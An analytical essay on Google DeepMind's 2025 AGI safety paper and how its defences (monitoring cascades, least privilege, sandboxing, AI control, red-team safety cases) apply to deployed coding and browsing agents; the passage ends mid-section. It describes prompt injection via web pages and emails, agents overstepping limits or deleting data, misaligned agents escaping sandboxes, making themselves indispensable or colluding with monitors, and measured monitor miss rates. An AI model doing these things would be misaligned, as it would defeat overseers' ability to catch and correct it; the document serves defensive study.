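# Google DeepMind's 2025 AGI safety approach and deployed AI agents: what it covers and what it leaves out

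## The 2025 paper and the risks it sets aside

In April 2025 Google DeepMind published *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), its plan for preventing the worst harms that very capable AI systems could do. The paper is about 145 pages long and describes the plan as a research agenda with many problems still open. Its thirty authors include DeepMind co-founder Shane Legg. The first author is Rohin Shah, whom Wiblin introduces on the 80,000 Hours podcast as the company's head of AGI alignment and safety.

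*Taking a responsible path to AGI* (Dragan, Shah and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind's announcement of the paper, defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks. The plan in the paper is for a more capable system, one that matches or beats the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. Little in the plan was new to specialists. When Filan (2025) raised this in *45*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, co-author Samuel Albanie answered that an absence of novelty might be a sign of a maturing field. He said the paper was meant to state the reasons for DeepMind's choices and let people inside and outside the company criticise them.

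The plan covers chatbots as well as agents. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a browser, a code editor or a payment service. These tools bring new risks. In one example from the plan, a system with harmful goals could more easily smuggle out a copy of its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) if it had tools for scanning networks. Wide deployment adds to the risk because it makes the systems harder for people to monitor. Shah and colleagues keep the same general approach for agents as for chatbots, but they want much more work on the controls over an agent's tools.

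### Severe harm and the four risk areas

"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" covers only severe harm, which it defines as an incident "consequential enough to significantly harm humanity". For most risks of a new technology, it favors releasing the technology in stages, watching what goes wrong and then tightening the safeguards. Waiting for a harm this severe to happen would be too dangerous, so it argues for taking precautions without waiting for the evidence. It sets no exact threshold for severe harm. A fatal crash of a self-driving car falls below it, since human drivers regularly cause fatal crashes, and the permanent destruction of humanity is clearly above it. For everything in between, the paper argues that society should decide what counts as severe, rather than Google DeepMind.

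Shah and colleagues then sort harms into four areas by the kind of safeguard that might prevent them. In misuse, a user intentionally gets the AI system to cause harm against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to help attack critical infrastructure. In misalignment, the AI system knowingly causes harm against the developer's intent. For instance, it might give its human overseers confident answers that pass their checks, even though it has information showing that the answers are wrong. Dragan and colleagues give a more everyday example, in which someone asks an AI system to book cinema tickets and it breaks into the ticketing system to get seats that other people already hold.

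"Knowingly" has a technical meaning here. The cause of the harm must lie in the system or its training and be detectable there in principle, even if the system cannot put it into words. A learned bias against a group of loan applicants therefore counts as misalignment. If a system jokes about death with a user and has no information that the user is at a funeral, the cause lies outside the system and the harm counts as a mistake.

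A mistake is a short sequence of AI outputs that causes harm the system did not foresee. In the paper's example, an agent running a power grid overloads a transmission line without knowing that the line needs maintenance, and causes a power cut. In its announcement, the company calls this area "accidents". Structural risks are harms that arise from the interaction of several people, organisations or AI systems, with no single one at fault. According to the paper, incentives and culture drive these risks.

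These definitions apply to harms from AI in general, so they cover small incidents as well as catastrophes. Shah and colleagues state that the areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. A misaligned system might recruit a criminal to help steal its weights, which would be both misalignment and misuse. Filan raised a similar case without a human criminal, in which a misaligned AI system misuses another by asking it for dangerous information.

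In *On Google's Safety Plan*, the blogger Zvi interprets the four areas as a classification by fault, and warns that fault is a poor guide to how best to prevent a harm. His example is a person who hands more and more decisions to an AI system and gradually loses the ability to run their own life. Nobody has misused anything, the system has done what its user wanted, and no particular output was a mistake. Zvi notes that this would count as a structural risk under the paper's classification, which he finds odd for a harm involving one person and one machine.

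### The defences and the assumptions behind them

The plan puts some safeguards in the model and others around it. For model-level defences, developers train the model to refuse harmful requests, which guards against misuse, and try to reward only good behaviour, which guards against misalignment. When the work becomes too difficult for people to judge unaided, AI systems help them judge it, an approach called amplified oversight. For example, two copies of a model may point out flaws in each other's answers to a human judge. System-level defences are there in case the training fails. They include monitoring (checking an agent's inputs, reasoning or actions for signs of harm, and responding), access control (rules on which users may use a model, and on which data and tools an agent may use) and sandboxing (running an agent in a computing environment it should be unable to leave). This approach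 comes from computer security and treats the AI system as an untrusted insider.

Nearly all of these defences apply to one AI system or to the company that runs it. The main exception, which Shah and colleagues call societal readiness, is using AI to strengthen the rest of society, for instance by quickly fixing software vulnerabilities in critical infrastructure.

The paper's choice of defences depends on how fast AI is expected to advance. It treats the timing as very uncertain but considers it plausible that powerful AI systems will exist by 2030. It therefore favours an "anytime" approach, with safeguards that a developer could add to present methods at short notice. It leaves slower foundational research out of the plan but encourages others to fund it. System-level defences suit this approach well because a company can put them around a model it has already trained.

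Shah and colleagues also assume that progress is roughly continuous. If computing power and research effort grow gradually, they expect no large sudden jumps in general ability. They define continuity relative to those inputs, not to time, so a period in which AI systems speed up AI research could be continuous and still last only months. Continuous progress would let developers see an ability coming and prepare for it, for example by strengthening sandboxes before models can copy their own weights out. As evidence, they report finding only a few tasks in the literature on sudden gains where a model went from guessing to above 90% accuracy in one step of scaling. Their assumption allows for sudden improvements only if these are fairly small, rare and confined to a narrow skill.

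Filan asked how people would keep up if each step took only days. Albanie answered that developers would test and reassess at ever shorter intervals, and that AI systems would do much of the safety work. He also said that development would have to stop if no adequate safeguard was ready, which makes this approach depend heavily on developers' willingness to stop.

Zvi accepts the other assumptions but calls this one "scary as all hell". He argues that abilities may grow smoothly while the danger arrives all at once, because a new strategy becomes workable only when a system passes some threshold. He cites the jumps between OpenAI's GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 as examples. One of the paper's authors replied in the comments that jumps of that size fall well within the paper's definition of continuity and that the plan should handle larger ones. This reply addresses his examples better than his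 argument about thresholds. The paper describes thresholds as the most compelling objection but predicts that their effect will be small, because sudden leaps are rare in other technologies that also have thresholds. The assumption also covers only the abilities of models, so it leaves out the possibility that the behaviour of many agents together could change abruptly even while each agent improves by small steps.

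### The exclusion of structural risks

Shah and colleagues exclude structural risks from the plan and define them in two ways. The extended abstract describes them as harms from "multi-agent dynamics" that nobody could have averted by "changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment, or one system's safety controls". Here "agent" includes people and organisations as well as AI systems, a broader meaning than in the rest of the discussion.

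This criterion can be called the counterfactual test, because it involves imagining a single change and working out whether the harm would still have happened. In the power-grid example, one extra safety check on one system would have saved the line, so the harm is not structural. If thousands of firms hand their decisions to AI systems and people in general lose influence as a result, the harm is structural, because correcting any one of those systems would barely change the outcome. The wording leaves unclear what counts as "one system" when a company runs many copies of a model at once.

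Section 4.4 of the paper discusses structural harms more fully and defines them differently. No human or AI system intends a structural harm, which separates it from misuse and misalignment. Its cause must also extend over such a long period that "in principle there is plenty of time to counteract it". This time-scale criterion separates structural harms from mistakes, where the outputs follow so quickly that the social surroundings hardly change in the meantime. The paper's two definitions can classify the same harm differently, most obviously when it has many contributors and happens fast.

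The paper excludes structural risks for practical reasons. It describes them as a much bigger category than the others, with each risk often needing its own approach. An AI developer also has limited ability to address them, because the remedy is frequently a new norm or institution. Section 4.4 adds that what should count as a solution may itself be a political question involving many parties, and that a single technical fix for most of these problems is unlikely.

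Section 4.4 also has a list of examples, with the caution that some may not amount to severe harm:

- For individuals: AI entertainment and artificial companions may draw people away from real relationships and pursuits, work done by machines may weaken the sense of achievement, and a flood of AI-generated information may leave people unsure what to trust.
- For societies: AI systems may take over political and economic responsibilities until humanity has gradually lost control. Misinformation and inequality may strain democracies, surveillance may entrench dictatorships, and reliance on the same assistant for moral decisions may freeze a society's values. AI systems might also turn out to be conscious, which would raise the question of how to treat them.
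- For the world: AI may upset the balance between attack and defence by making attacks easier to deny.

Some of these risks don't fit the counterfactual test well. A person who spends every evening with an artificial companion could in principle stop, and that change would have prevented their loss. More strikingly, no item on the list is about AI agents dealing directly with one another, even though the definition begins with multi-agent dynamics. Zvi, who noticed the same omission, writes that as soon as two agents interact or compete, illegal or harmful results can follow without any person or system being obviously to blame. He wanted more on shared resources that everyone overuses and on costs that fall on outsiders.

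Filan asked Albanie which requests become dangerous when AI systems make them of each other. Albanie said the paper defers that question, although the threat is becoming more prominent and he expected much more work on it. Monitoring and access control would cover part of the problem, but not harm that builds up bit by bit across many actors, perhaps with systems from different developers. Albanie said the approach does not explicitly handle that case.

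The plan's approach to misuse has a related limit. Shah and colleagues assume that dangerous abilities will appear in the leading models of a few central developers, who can then restrict access to them. They concede that such abilities might one day come from combining several components, each easy to reproduce. Safeguards on one component would then achieve little, since an attacker could rebuild it without them.

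"An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security" says that its work could also help with structural risks. Better alignment techniques would let developers train a model towards almost any chosen behaviour, so governments could require behaviour that is hard to define exactly. This is a fair point, but it depends on someone choosing the behaviour and making every relevant developer comply.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* also leaves out mistakes. It argues that, with no adversary involved, ordinary safety engineering should work about as well on AI mistakes as on human ones, and that severe harm from mistakes is much less likely than from misuse or misalignment. The main exceptions it raises are military uses and research that unknowingly produces a dangerous technology. For cases that need more assurance, the paper recommends keeping AI out of situations with extreme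 stakes, putting its actions through a separate safety check before they take effect, and deploying it in stages. The paper does not claim that structural risks are unlikely. It leaves them out because they are hard for a developer to address, which is unrelated to how much harm they might do.

Shah and colleagues acknowledge that this leaves much to other people. They write that a full approach would also discuss governance, which they consider "equally if not more important" than the technical work. Even preventing misuse, which the plan does cover, requires companies to cooperate, because if one developer installs the safeguards and its competitors do not, an attacker can switch to a less secure system.

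### How readers received the paper

Zvi praised DeepMind at length for publishing a plan at all and for stating openly what it left out. He did not object to a company declining to do the work of governments, but he doubted that amplified oversight would hold up with much more capable systems. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the rival laboratory Anthropic, commended DeepMind's honesty about misalignment in his newsletter Import AI (2025), and was puzzled that such alarming statements from the industry drew so little attention. Fortune (2025) reported that the paper had failed to win over some AI safety experts. It also found "subtle jabs" at Anthropic and OpenAI, which is a strong reading of a short passage. In that passage, DeepMind says that it puts more emphasis than Anthropic on robust training, monitoring and security, and that it treats automated alignment research as a help, while OpenAI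 treats it as the main aim.

A different doubt was whether the company would act on the plan. One reader of the authors' online summary liked its content but thought that safety at Google DeepMind depended less on good plans from the safety team than on the leadership's willingness to do moderately costly things. The reader thought the same of Anthropic.

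## One coding agent under monitoring, access control and sandboxing

A hypothetical company uses a coding agent to maintain the software for its online shop. An employee asks the agent to find out why the shop charges some customers twice. The agent reads the company's code, looks up documentation on the web, edits several files, runs the tests and submits a fix for release. The agent runs on a model from an outside AI developer, whose servers receive every request and return every answer.

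The developer worries about misuse by the company and misalignment in the agent. Shah and colleagues propose separate system-level defences for each, although monitoring works much the same way in both.

### Checks on users and their requests

The defences against misuse begin before the agent does any work. If tests show that a model could give serious help with cyberattacks, for example, the developer can restrict that ability to vetted users with approved purposes. The shop might have to submit a statement of intended use, much as university researchers submit protocols for work that could also serve harmful ends. The developer could also ask for government-issued ID, check the applicant against lists of known terrorists and review their past requests. Shah and colleagues take much of this from US banks, which must verify their customers' identities by law.

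An account opened for honest work can later change hands, so the developer keeps comparing the shop's requests with its stated purpose. Banks watch for sudden jumps in activity and for new account owners, and an AI developer could do the same. A shop that once asked for help with billing software and now wants help getting into other firms' networks would stand out.

Strict vetting also shuts out people with good reasons to use the model. Developers could exclude fewer of these people by opening the model to everyone and checking permissions only when a request involves a dangerous ability. They could also offer the public a version without that ability, but researchers dispute whether present methods remove knowledge from a model or only make it harder to access.

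Once the shop has access, classifiers check its requests and the model's answers for signs of misuse. The kind that needs the least computation is a probe, a small program that reads the numbers inside the model as it processes a request. A language model trained to score harm needs more computation and takes longer to adjust, but can detect subtler signs. Human reviewers are the slowest, but may not fall for some tricks that fool language models. Shah and colleagues recommend combining these methods because they tend to fail on different cases. They note that research on some of these combinations had not yet measured how much combining the methods helps.

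Besides the latest request, a classifier can process the rest of the conversation, the user's earlier conversations or even other users' conversations. Each addition requires more computing power, and some intrude on privacy.

The developer can then match the response to the strength of the suspicion. If the suspicion is weak, the developer can add an instruction that steers the model towards refusing, or have another model rewrite the answer without the harmful part. An honest programmer who sets off a false alarm may barely notice these milder responses. If the suspicion is strong, the developer can block the answer, switch the user to a weaker model or end the conversation.

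### The agent as an untrusted insider

Vetting the shop doesn't stop an agent from causing harm by itself. An outsider might also take control of the agent through prompt injection, which means planting instructions in material the agent reads, such as a web page. Shah and colleagues address both problems with methods companies use against untrustworthy employees.

The agent gets its own identity and permissions on the shop's systems, so the logs can show which actions were the agent's. The permissions follow the principle of least privilege, which gives a person or program only the access needed for its task. To fix the double charges, the agent needs to read the billing code and run tests. It doesn't need customers' card numbers, and a person can approve the release.

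Shah and colleagues argue that AI agents can work under much tighter limits than people because their tasks are narrower. They suggest that a coding agent might read the internet freely but send data only to a short list of approved sites. A human software engineer could hardly work that way. The argument weakens as an agent's tasks broaden, because a general assistant that handles code, email and purchases would need many of the permissions that a human employee has.

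Logging and anomaly detection deal with actions that the agent's permissions allow. If the agent suddenly opens files unrelated to billing, anomaly detection can flag the change from its usual behaviour, and the logs help people work out what happened and repair any damage.

The sandbox surrounds all of this. Its strength depends on its trusted computing base, which is all the software that must work correctly for the barrier to hold. An ordinary sandbox relies on a large amount of such code, which inevitably contains flaws, and the paper predicts that AI systems would eventually be able to escape. It proposes disconnecting the model's environment from other networks and leaving a single narrow interface. That makes the trusted code small enough for engineers to prove mathematically that it meets its specification.

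Even a perfect sandbox would not make the agent's fix safe, because the shop wants to use the new code outside the sandbox, and any harmful flaw would leave with the code through the approved route. A person or an automated system still has to inspect the code.

Sandboxes are also inconvenient. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article on the company's coding agent, describes them as safe but hard to maintain. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and any task that requires network access breaks the isolation. Users therefore have a reason to loosen the sandbox just when the agent becomes more useful.

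Security against misaligned AI is meant for the case where training has failed. Shah and colleagues call their thinking on it "particularly tentative" and expect it to change significantly.

### Approval by the user

The shop's employee can serve as another check. Shah and colleagues suggest that agents explain their plans and ask for approval before consequential actions. They also favour bounded autonomy, in which an agent carries out well-defined tasks with clearly limited resources. They think this sacrifices little, because work such as finding cures for diseases requires deep expertise but rarely full autonomy. They add that keeping people in control may reduce some structural risks by preserving human agency.

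That benefit depends on people making the decisions themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the agent's requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the company ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. In each session, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

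Anthropic published these figures to explain why it was making the automated check the default. The testers were not working on their own projects, and people might be more careful with code they depend on. Still, the decline over a session looks like ordinary fatigue, which would affect the shop's employee too.

Asking users fewer, larger questions may work better. The same users reject 3% of individual permission requests but 39% of the agent's plans. This supports the suggestion that an agent should explain how it intends to do a task, and counts against asking for permission at every step.

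### Two-stage monitoring in numbers

The developer can't afford to have people or its most capable models examine everything its agents do, so Shah and colleagues propose a cascade. A check that takes little compute screens everything and flags anything that might be harmful, even though this produces many false alarms. Slower checks then examine the flagged actions.

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the developer's agents carry out 1,000,000 tasks, of which 100 are harmful. The first check catches 95% of the harmful tasks and wrongly flags 2% of the harmless ones. Everything it flags goes to a second check, which catches 90% of the harmful tasks it receives and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. People review whatever the second check flags.

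| Stage | Harmful tasks | Harmless tasks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 100 | 999,900 | 1,000,000 |
| Sent to the second check | 95 | 19,998 | 20,093 |
| Sent to people | about 86 | about 200 | about 286 |
| Never seen by people | about 14 | about 999,700 | about 999,714 |

The second check reduces the number of tasks people must review from 20,093 to about 286. At ten minutes each, this cuts the review time from about 3,350 hours to 48. It also raises the share of reviewed tasks that are harmful from fewer than one in 200 to nearly a third. However, the second check clears nine or ten harmful tasks that the first had caught. Another five never reach the second check, so improving it alone could not catch them.

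False alarms on real actions may be harder to remove. Anthropic tested a similar two-stage check on 10,000 real actions by its coding agent and on another 52 that went beyond what the user had authorised. The first stage wrongly flagged 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the unauthorised ones. After both stages, the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary actions and missed 17% of the unauthorised ones.

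Those rates imply that the second stage wrongly flagged almost 5% of the harmless actions it received, compared with 1% in the invented example. One likely reason is that the first stage had already removed the easy cases, leaving harmless actions that look dangerous. At the same rates, the two checks would flag about 4,080 of the million tasks, only 83 of them harmful. The comparison is rough because Anthropic counted single actions, while the example counts whole tasks. Because the miss rate was measured on only 52 cases, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 30%.

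In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check correctly identified an action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as something the user had agreed to. A request to tidy up some code, for instance, is not permission to overwrite its history. Making the check better at identifying dangerous commands would not fix this, because the mistake is about what the user meant.

OpenAI's experience suggests that monitoring can leave few cases for human review. According to the trade publication SecurityBrief New Zealand, the company monitored tens of millions of trajectories (full records of an agent's steps on one task) from its internal coding agents over five months. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many because OpenAI staff were deliberately testing the system, and none set off the highest-level alert. The monitor also flagged every interaction that employees had separately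 reported, but this is weak evidence about problems the monitor misses, because employees can report only what they notice.

The calculation assumes that a monitor can judge each trajectory alone and that any harm is visible within it. Suppose one of the shop's agents deletes an old backup because a second copy exists. The next day, another agent deletes the second copy, believing the first still exists. Each deletion looks sensible within its own trajectory, so a monitor that correctly judged each trajectory on its own contents could approve both, and the shop would lose its data.

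This loss isn't structural by the counterfactual test, because one extra safety check on the second agent would have prevented it. The monitoring can therefore miss some harms that the plan is supposed to cover. A monitor that compared trajectories could catch the harm in this case, because one company holds both records. Shah and colleagues list earlier conversations, including other users' conversations, as possible evidence of misuse. But their discussion of monitoring a misaligned agent covers detecting and responding to dangerous actions, and doesn't explain how to find harm that is visible only across several trajectories.

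### What to do after an alarm

Suppose that the monitor flags one of the agent's changes to the billing code. Shah and colleagues describe three main responses:

- **Shutdown:** The developer stops the agent and hands its work to a more trusted system. This is so costly that the monitor would have to be almost certain, and the authors think that even a very confident alarm should usually lead to an audit first.
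- **Audit:** A more detailed investigation tries to establish whether the agent is seriously misaligned. This also takes a lot of effort, so it requires a fairly reliable alarm.
- **Replacement:** The system swaps the suspicious action for a safer one, perhaps from a more trusted model. It can also ask the same agent for several alternatives and use the least suspicious. If they all look suspicious, there is more reason for an audit.

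Anthropic uses a mild form of the last approach. When its system blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to look for a safer way. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and refers the matter to a person. A false alarm therefore usually means the agent has to make one more attempt.

False alarms add up over long tasks. If a task involves 200 checked actions and each harmless one has an independent 0.4% chance of setting off a false alarm, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 55% when all the actions are harmless. A rule that ended the task at every alarm would therefore stop most harmless tasks of that length.

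Doing nothing is often a safe fallback. If the shop's agent stops before releasing its fix, some customers keep paying twice until a person takes over, which is no worse than before. But stopping the agent halfway through moving the payment records to a new database could do more damage than letting it finish.

Shah and colleagues illustrate the problem with a self-driving car heading for a wall. After blocking the system's next action, something else has to steer. Another agent could take over, but a safer, less capable one may be unable to manage what a more capable agent has started. Engineers have methods for calculating which states a car or robot can safely recover from, but nobody yet knows how to apply them to the open-ended work of a language model, let alone to an AI system that helps run a company or a country.

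An agent that intends to do harm later also has an incentive to make itself indispensable, so that nobody dares to switch it off. Regular drills in which the fallback takes over for a while would reveal this dependence early. The paper acknowledges that a powerful agent might anticipate the fallback and plan for it.

### Several AI systems at once

The plan excludes structural risks, but parts of it involve several AI systems. For amplified oversight, the plan is to focus most on debate, in which two copies of a model criticise each other's answers. In the paper's example, a lawyer would need a very long time to check a legal contract of several thousand pages, but could quickly judge a few faulty lines if a second AI system pointed them out. The most expensive stage of a monitoring cascade could also use debate to check the shop's code.

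The evidence for debate is mixed. Shah and colleagues cite experiments in which it helped judges who could not see the text under discussion. Kenton and colleagues found that when a weak judge had the same information as the debaters, debate did not do significantly better than asking the judge directly. Debate also has an unsolved theoretical problem. A dishonest debater can build an argument from many steps, one of them false, so that neither debater knows which one it is. The honest debater then can't show the judge where the error lies.

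The plan also covers what Shah and colleagues call collusion, in which a misaligned monitor could choose not to report a misaligned agent. The simplest protection is a monitor too weak to recognise its situation and coordinate with the agent, but such a monitor may also fail to understand what a stronger agent is doing. Another option is to use the previous generation of the model as the monitor. This works if developers succeeded in aligning that generation, but the second line of defence should not assume they did.

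The paper recommends testing stronger monitors frequently for collusion with the agent. Developers can take records of real work, alter them slightly to include bad behaviour and check whether the monitor flags it. To protect a misaligned agent, a monitor would have to stay silent almost every time, since even occasional alarms could expose the agent. This makes collusion easier to test for than many other kinds of misalignment, as long as the monitor can't tell the tests from real cases.

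Developers can also limit what the monitor reads. Shah and colleagues mention having another system reword the agent's output and remove irrelevant details before the monitor sees it. Anthropic goes further and shows its automated check only the user's messages and the agent's actions. It hides the agent's explanations to keep the agent from talking the check into approving something. In the company's tests, including the explanations and the results of earlier actions made the check worse at catching unauthorised actions.

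Coding agents now also pass parts of their work to subagents. A subagent treats the main agent's instruction as if it came from the user, so a task the user never wanted can look authorised. Anthropic's check therefore examines the task when the main agent hands it over, while the user's original request is still visible. When the subagent finishes, the check reviews its full record, because the subagent may have picked up instructions from a file or web page. If the check finds something suspicious, it adds a warning to the results.

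In all these cases, one organisation can inspect, test and change every AI system involved. But if the shop's agent dealt with a supplier's agent, the shop could not read the other agent's full record or change its controls.

### Safety cases that rest on supervision

Before deploying the agent, the developer should be able to explain why it expects no severe harm. A safety case is a structured argument for this, backed by evidence. For a weak model, the safety case can simply show that the model is unable to cause such harm. For a model that could cause it, Shah and colleagues turn to supervision, often called AI control. The developer then argues that it would notice and stop a harmful action in time, even if the model were misaligned.

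To test this claim, a group of people called a red team plays the misaligned AI system. For the shop's agent, the red team might take over the coding model and try to slip security flaws in its work past the developer's usual defences. The developer must decide in advance which models the red team controls and what each side may do. If the red team has fewer options than a real misaligned agent would have, the test will overstate how well the defences work.

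Anthropic has published results from a related exercise in which Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Anthropic strengthened its automated check in response, and Apollo then tried a separate set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. The new version caught about half of the attacks the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. Over both sets, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The improvement carried over to new attacks, but all of them came from the same testers, and others might find different weaknesses.

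A miss rate of 7% or 17% might be acceptable for ordinary software faults, but it would be far too high if a single missed action could cause severe harm. A safety case therefore can't rest on the monitor's accuracy alone. It also needs least privilege and the sandbox to limit the damage from any one missed action, and evidence that the defences don't fail together.

Shah and colleagues expect even this combination to become insufficient for highly capable systems. People can usually recognise unsafe output from present models, so the main difficulty is checking enough of it. With more capable models, people may read harmful code and fail to see what is wrong with it. Supervision would then depend on methods such as debate, which are still unproven.

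## Google's browsing and coding agents in service

Google runs several of these defences on agents that the public can use. Its Chrome browser has an agent that visits websites, fills in forms and puts goods in a shopping cart for the user. Gemini Spark, a personal agent, does similar work over longer periods and can also use the user's email, calendar and files. Google uses other agents internally to write code.

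A browsing agent constantly reads text written by strangers, often while it has access to the user's accounts. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025), which sets out Google's defences for the Chrome agent, identifies prompt injection as the main new threat to all such agents. An attacker can plant instructions on a malicious site, in an advert or in a customer review on a reputable shop's page. The agent might then spend the user's money or send private data to the attacker.

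### Safeguards on the browsing agent in Chrome

If a user asks the Chrome agent to buy a blue T-shirt, a planner model reads the shop's pages and proposes each step. Before Chrome carries out a step, a second model, which Google calls the User Alignment Critic, checks whether it serves the user's request. If a planted instruction has led the planner to propose opening the user's email, the critic should veto the step because email has nothing to do with buying a T-shirt. The planner then receives feedback and tries again. After repeated failures, it can hand the task back to the user.

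The critic receives only metadata about the proposed step, never the raw web page, so text that an attacker puts on the page doesn't reach it directly. With less context, however, it might reject a sensible step whose purpose is clear only from the page, and the user then has to wait for a new plan. A harmful step that fits the user's request is also hard to catch. For example, if a fake review leads the planner to choose the most expensive T-shirt by claiming that no other will fit, adding it to the cart still looks like shopping for T-shirts. The planner and critic are both versions of Gemini, so they may share some weaknesses.

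Another safeguard limits which sites the agent can use. Browsers normally stop one website from reading another's data, but an agent weakens this separation by carrying information between sites. Google's design gives each task two lists, one of sites the agent may only read and one of sites where it may also click and type. A separate component that never reads web content decides which sites are relevant. Chrome hides everything else from the model, including unrelated adverts on a relevant page. An attacker who took over the planner on the shop's site could not use it to fetch data from the user's bank.

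The limits can interfere with a task that turns out to need an unexpected site. Google therefore started with a simpler version that tracked only the sites where the agent may both read and act, and planned to adjust the limits after seeing how they affected real tasks. Even the full design does not remove malicious text planted on a site that the task requires, such as a review on the T-shirt shop's own page, because that site is an approved source.

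Chrome also asks the user to confirm sensitive steps. It asks before the agent visits a site on a fixed list, which includes banks and medical services, and before the agent signs in with a saved password, which the model can't read directly. Before a purchase, a message or another consequential action, the agent "will try to pause" and either ask permission or let the user finish the step. This last protection is less certain than the fixed list because the system first has to recognise that the action is consequential.

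Confirmation requests can stop honest errors as well as attacks, but they take up the user's time, and Anthropic's testers grew less careful as they received more of them. Chrome shows these requests only at important moments, which should reduce this fatigue. Shah and colleagues expected growing pressure for fewer checks, because users may prefer to give agents more autonomy as they become more reliable, and each extra explanation or decision adds to the user's mental load.

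Finally, a classifier checks every page the agent sees for planted instructions and blocks actions that result from them. It runs alongside the planner, so it should add little delay, but a false alarm could interrupt a harmless task. Parker concedes that it can't flag every attempt to influence the model. Google also tests the agent against automatically generated malicious sites and offers outside researchers up to $20,000 for demonstrating serious breaches. Parker gives no success rates for any of these safeguards.

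### Gemini Spark and its live monitor

Google's safeguards have more to cover as Gemini Spark expands. Gangwar (2026) reported in *Gemini Spark can now do more things for you and is faster* that Google extended Spark in July 2026 to Ultra subscribers wherever the Gemini apps are available, except in the European Economic Area, the United Kingdom, Switzerland and Nigeria. Li (2026) reported in *Gemini ‘Task’ redesign integrates Spark into the main chat app* that Google was combining Spark with the main Gemini chat app in October.

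Spark can browse through the user's own copy of Chrome, where it has access to every site the user is signed in to. It can also use a separate browser on a remote computer and keep working after the user closes their laptop. A user can have up to 15 tasks running at once. Tasks can start at a set time or in response to an event, such as a delayed flight.

Google's help page for Spark, *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, describes safeguards much like those in Chrome. Spark limits its browsing to sites and actions relevant to the task. It is designed to ask before it sends messages, changes data, buys something or submits a form. There are exceptions, such as changing many private entries in Google's to-do list app at once.

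Google warns that these safeguards don't guarantee protection and tells users that their active supervision is the most important one. But a scheduled task may run while the user is offline and may be unable to stop an unintended action. Google therefore advises against scheduling sensitive tasks. This advice is reasonable, but it limits the use of a product whose main attraction is doing work in the background.

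Even a user who is watching Spark and sees it do something alarming could easily press the wrong Stop button and assume that the danger is over. The Stop button in Chrome's side panel ends the browsing but not the task. Spark then works out how to continue, and may switch to the remote browser or another tool. To cancel the task, the user has to press a different Stop button in Spark itself.

Google's own monitoring could help when the user isn't watching. In *Securing the future of AI agents*, Shah and Flynn (2026), who both also worked on the 2025 paper, report that Google has built a monitor for Spark using lessons from its internal coding agents. They write that the monitor lets the company respond in real time to problems such as unintentional data deletion. A later review may find the error only after the user has permanently lost the data.

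Shah and Flynn do not explain how the monitor works, how many harmful actions it catches or how often it interrupts harmless ones. A user therefore can't tell how much supervision it replaces. Dawn Song, a computer scientist at UC Berkeley, raised the problem of collusion in Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026). If a monitoring model protects the model it is supposed to watch, she said, the whole system of oversight breaks down. Her warning was about AI systems that monitor each other in general, not about evidence from Spark.

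### A million coding tasks

The lessons for Spark came from a prototype that reviews the records of Google's coding agents and passes suspicious events to people. Google DeepMind has used it to analyse a million coding tasks. Shah and Flynn report that the flagged events often occurred because the agent had misinterpreted its task or been too eager to achieve the user's goal, and that most did not come from adversarial intent. They published the finding alongside the AI Control Roadmap, the company's June 2026 plan for securing the agents it uses internally.

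This is useful evidence from real work, but Shah and Flynn don't give the number of flagged events or the share with each cause, so "most" could mean 51% or 99%. If the prototype flagged 1,000 events in a million tasks and 90% were innocent, 100 would still need another explanation. The finding also covers only what the prototype noticed, so the count would leave out any hostile action that an agent hid well.

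Under the 2025 paper's definitions, not all the innocent events count as mistakes, the category that the paper left out. Suppose the online shop asks its coding agent to clear out old test files, and the agent deletes a folder that the company still needs. If only a remark between two colleagues could have revealed that the folder was needed, the agent lacked the information and made a mistake. Shah and colleagues give a similar example from medicine, where staff often pass on important facts by word of mouth and an AI system that sees only the digital records may make bad decisions.

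If the agent had read a note saying that the folder was in use, and deleted the folder anyway because this was the quickest way to finish, that would be misalignment under the paper's broad meaning of "knowingly". The agent would have had the information, though it had no wish to harm the company. Overeagerness will often look like this. In Google DeepMind's own everyday example of misalignment, an agent breaks into a ticketing system to get cinema seats because it tries too hard to do what its user asked.

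Misinterpretation is harder to classify. Shah and colleagues attribute mistakes to a lack of ability or information. They give the example of an AI system that took a sarcastic remark for serious advice and suggested adding glue to pizza to make the cheese stick. However, the failure to recognise sarcasm could also have a cause within the system, which would make it misalignment, so two careful reviewers could put the same misreading in different categories.

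Many of the misinterpretations were therefore probably mistakes, and many of the overeager actions were probably misalignment. Nobody outside Google can estimate how many events fall into each category without seeing individual cases. Some of the flagged events presumably caused no harm and so belong to neither.

The finding is consistent with the paper's decision to leave mistakes out, because a deleted folder is far below the threshold of severe harm. Google's products guard against mistakes anyway. Chrome's critic resembles the separate safety check that the 2025 paper recommends and calls a shield. The paper's example is an AI system for cooling data centres, in which such checks helped keep conditions within safe limits. A monitor can catch an accidental deletion without first determining whether the agent was mistaken or misaligned.

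### Prompt injection and the four risk areas

Prompt injection is harder to fit into the paper's classification because the attacker is neither the user nor the AI system. For example, Spark might read an email with planted instructions and send the user's private messages to a stranger.

The user is the victim here, so this is not misuse in the ordinary sense. The paper compares its definition with an older one that includes anyone who "compromises an AI system" to undermine someone else's security, so a broad reading could include the stranger. But vetting users and checking their requests would achieve little, because the user is an honest customer who asked for a summary of their inbox.

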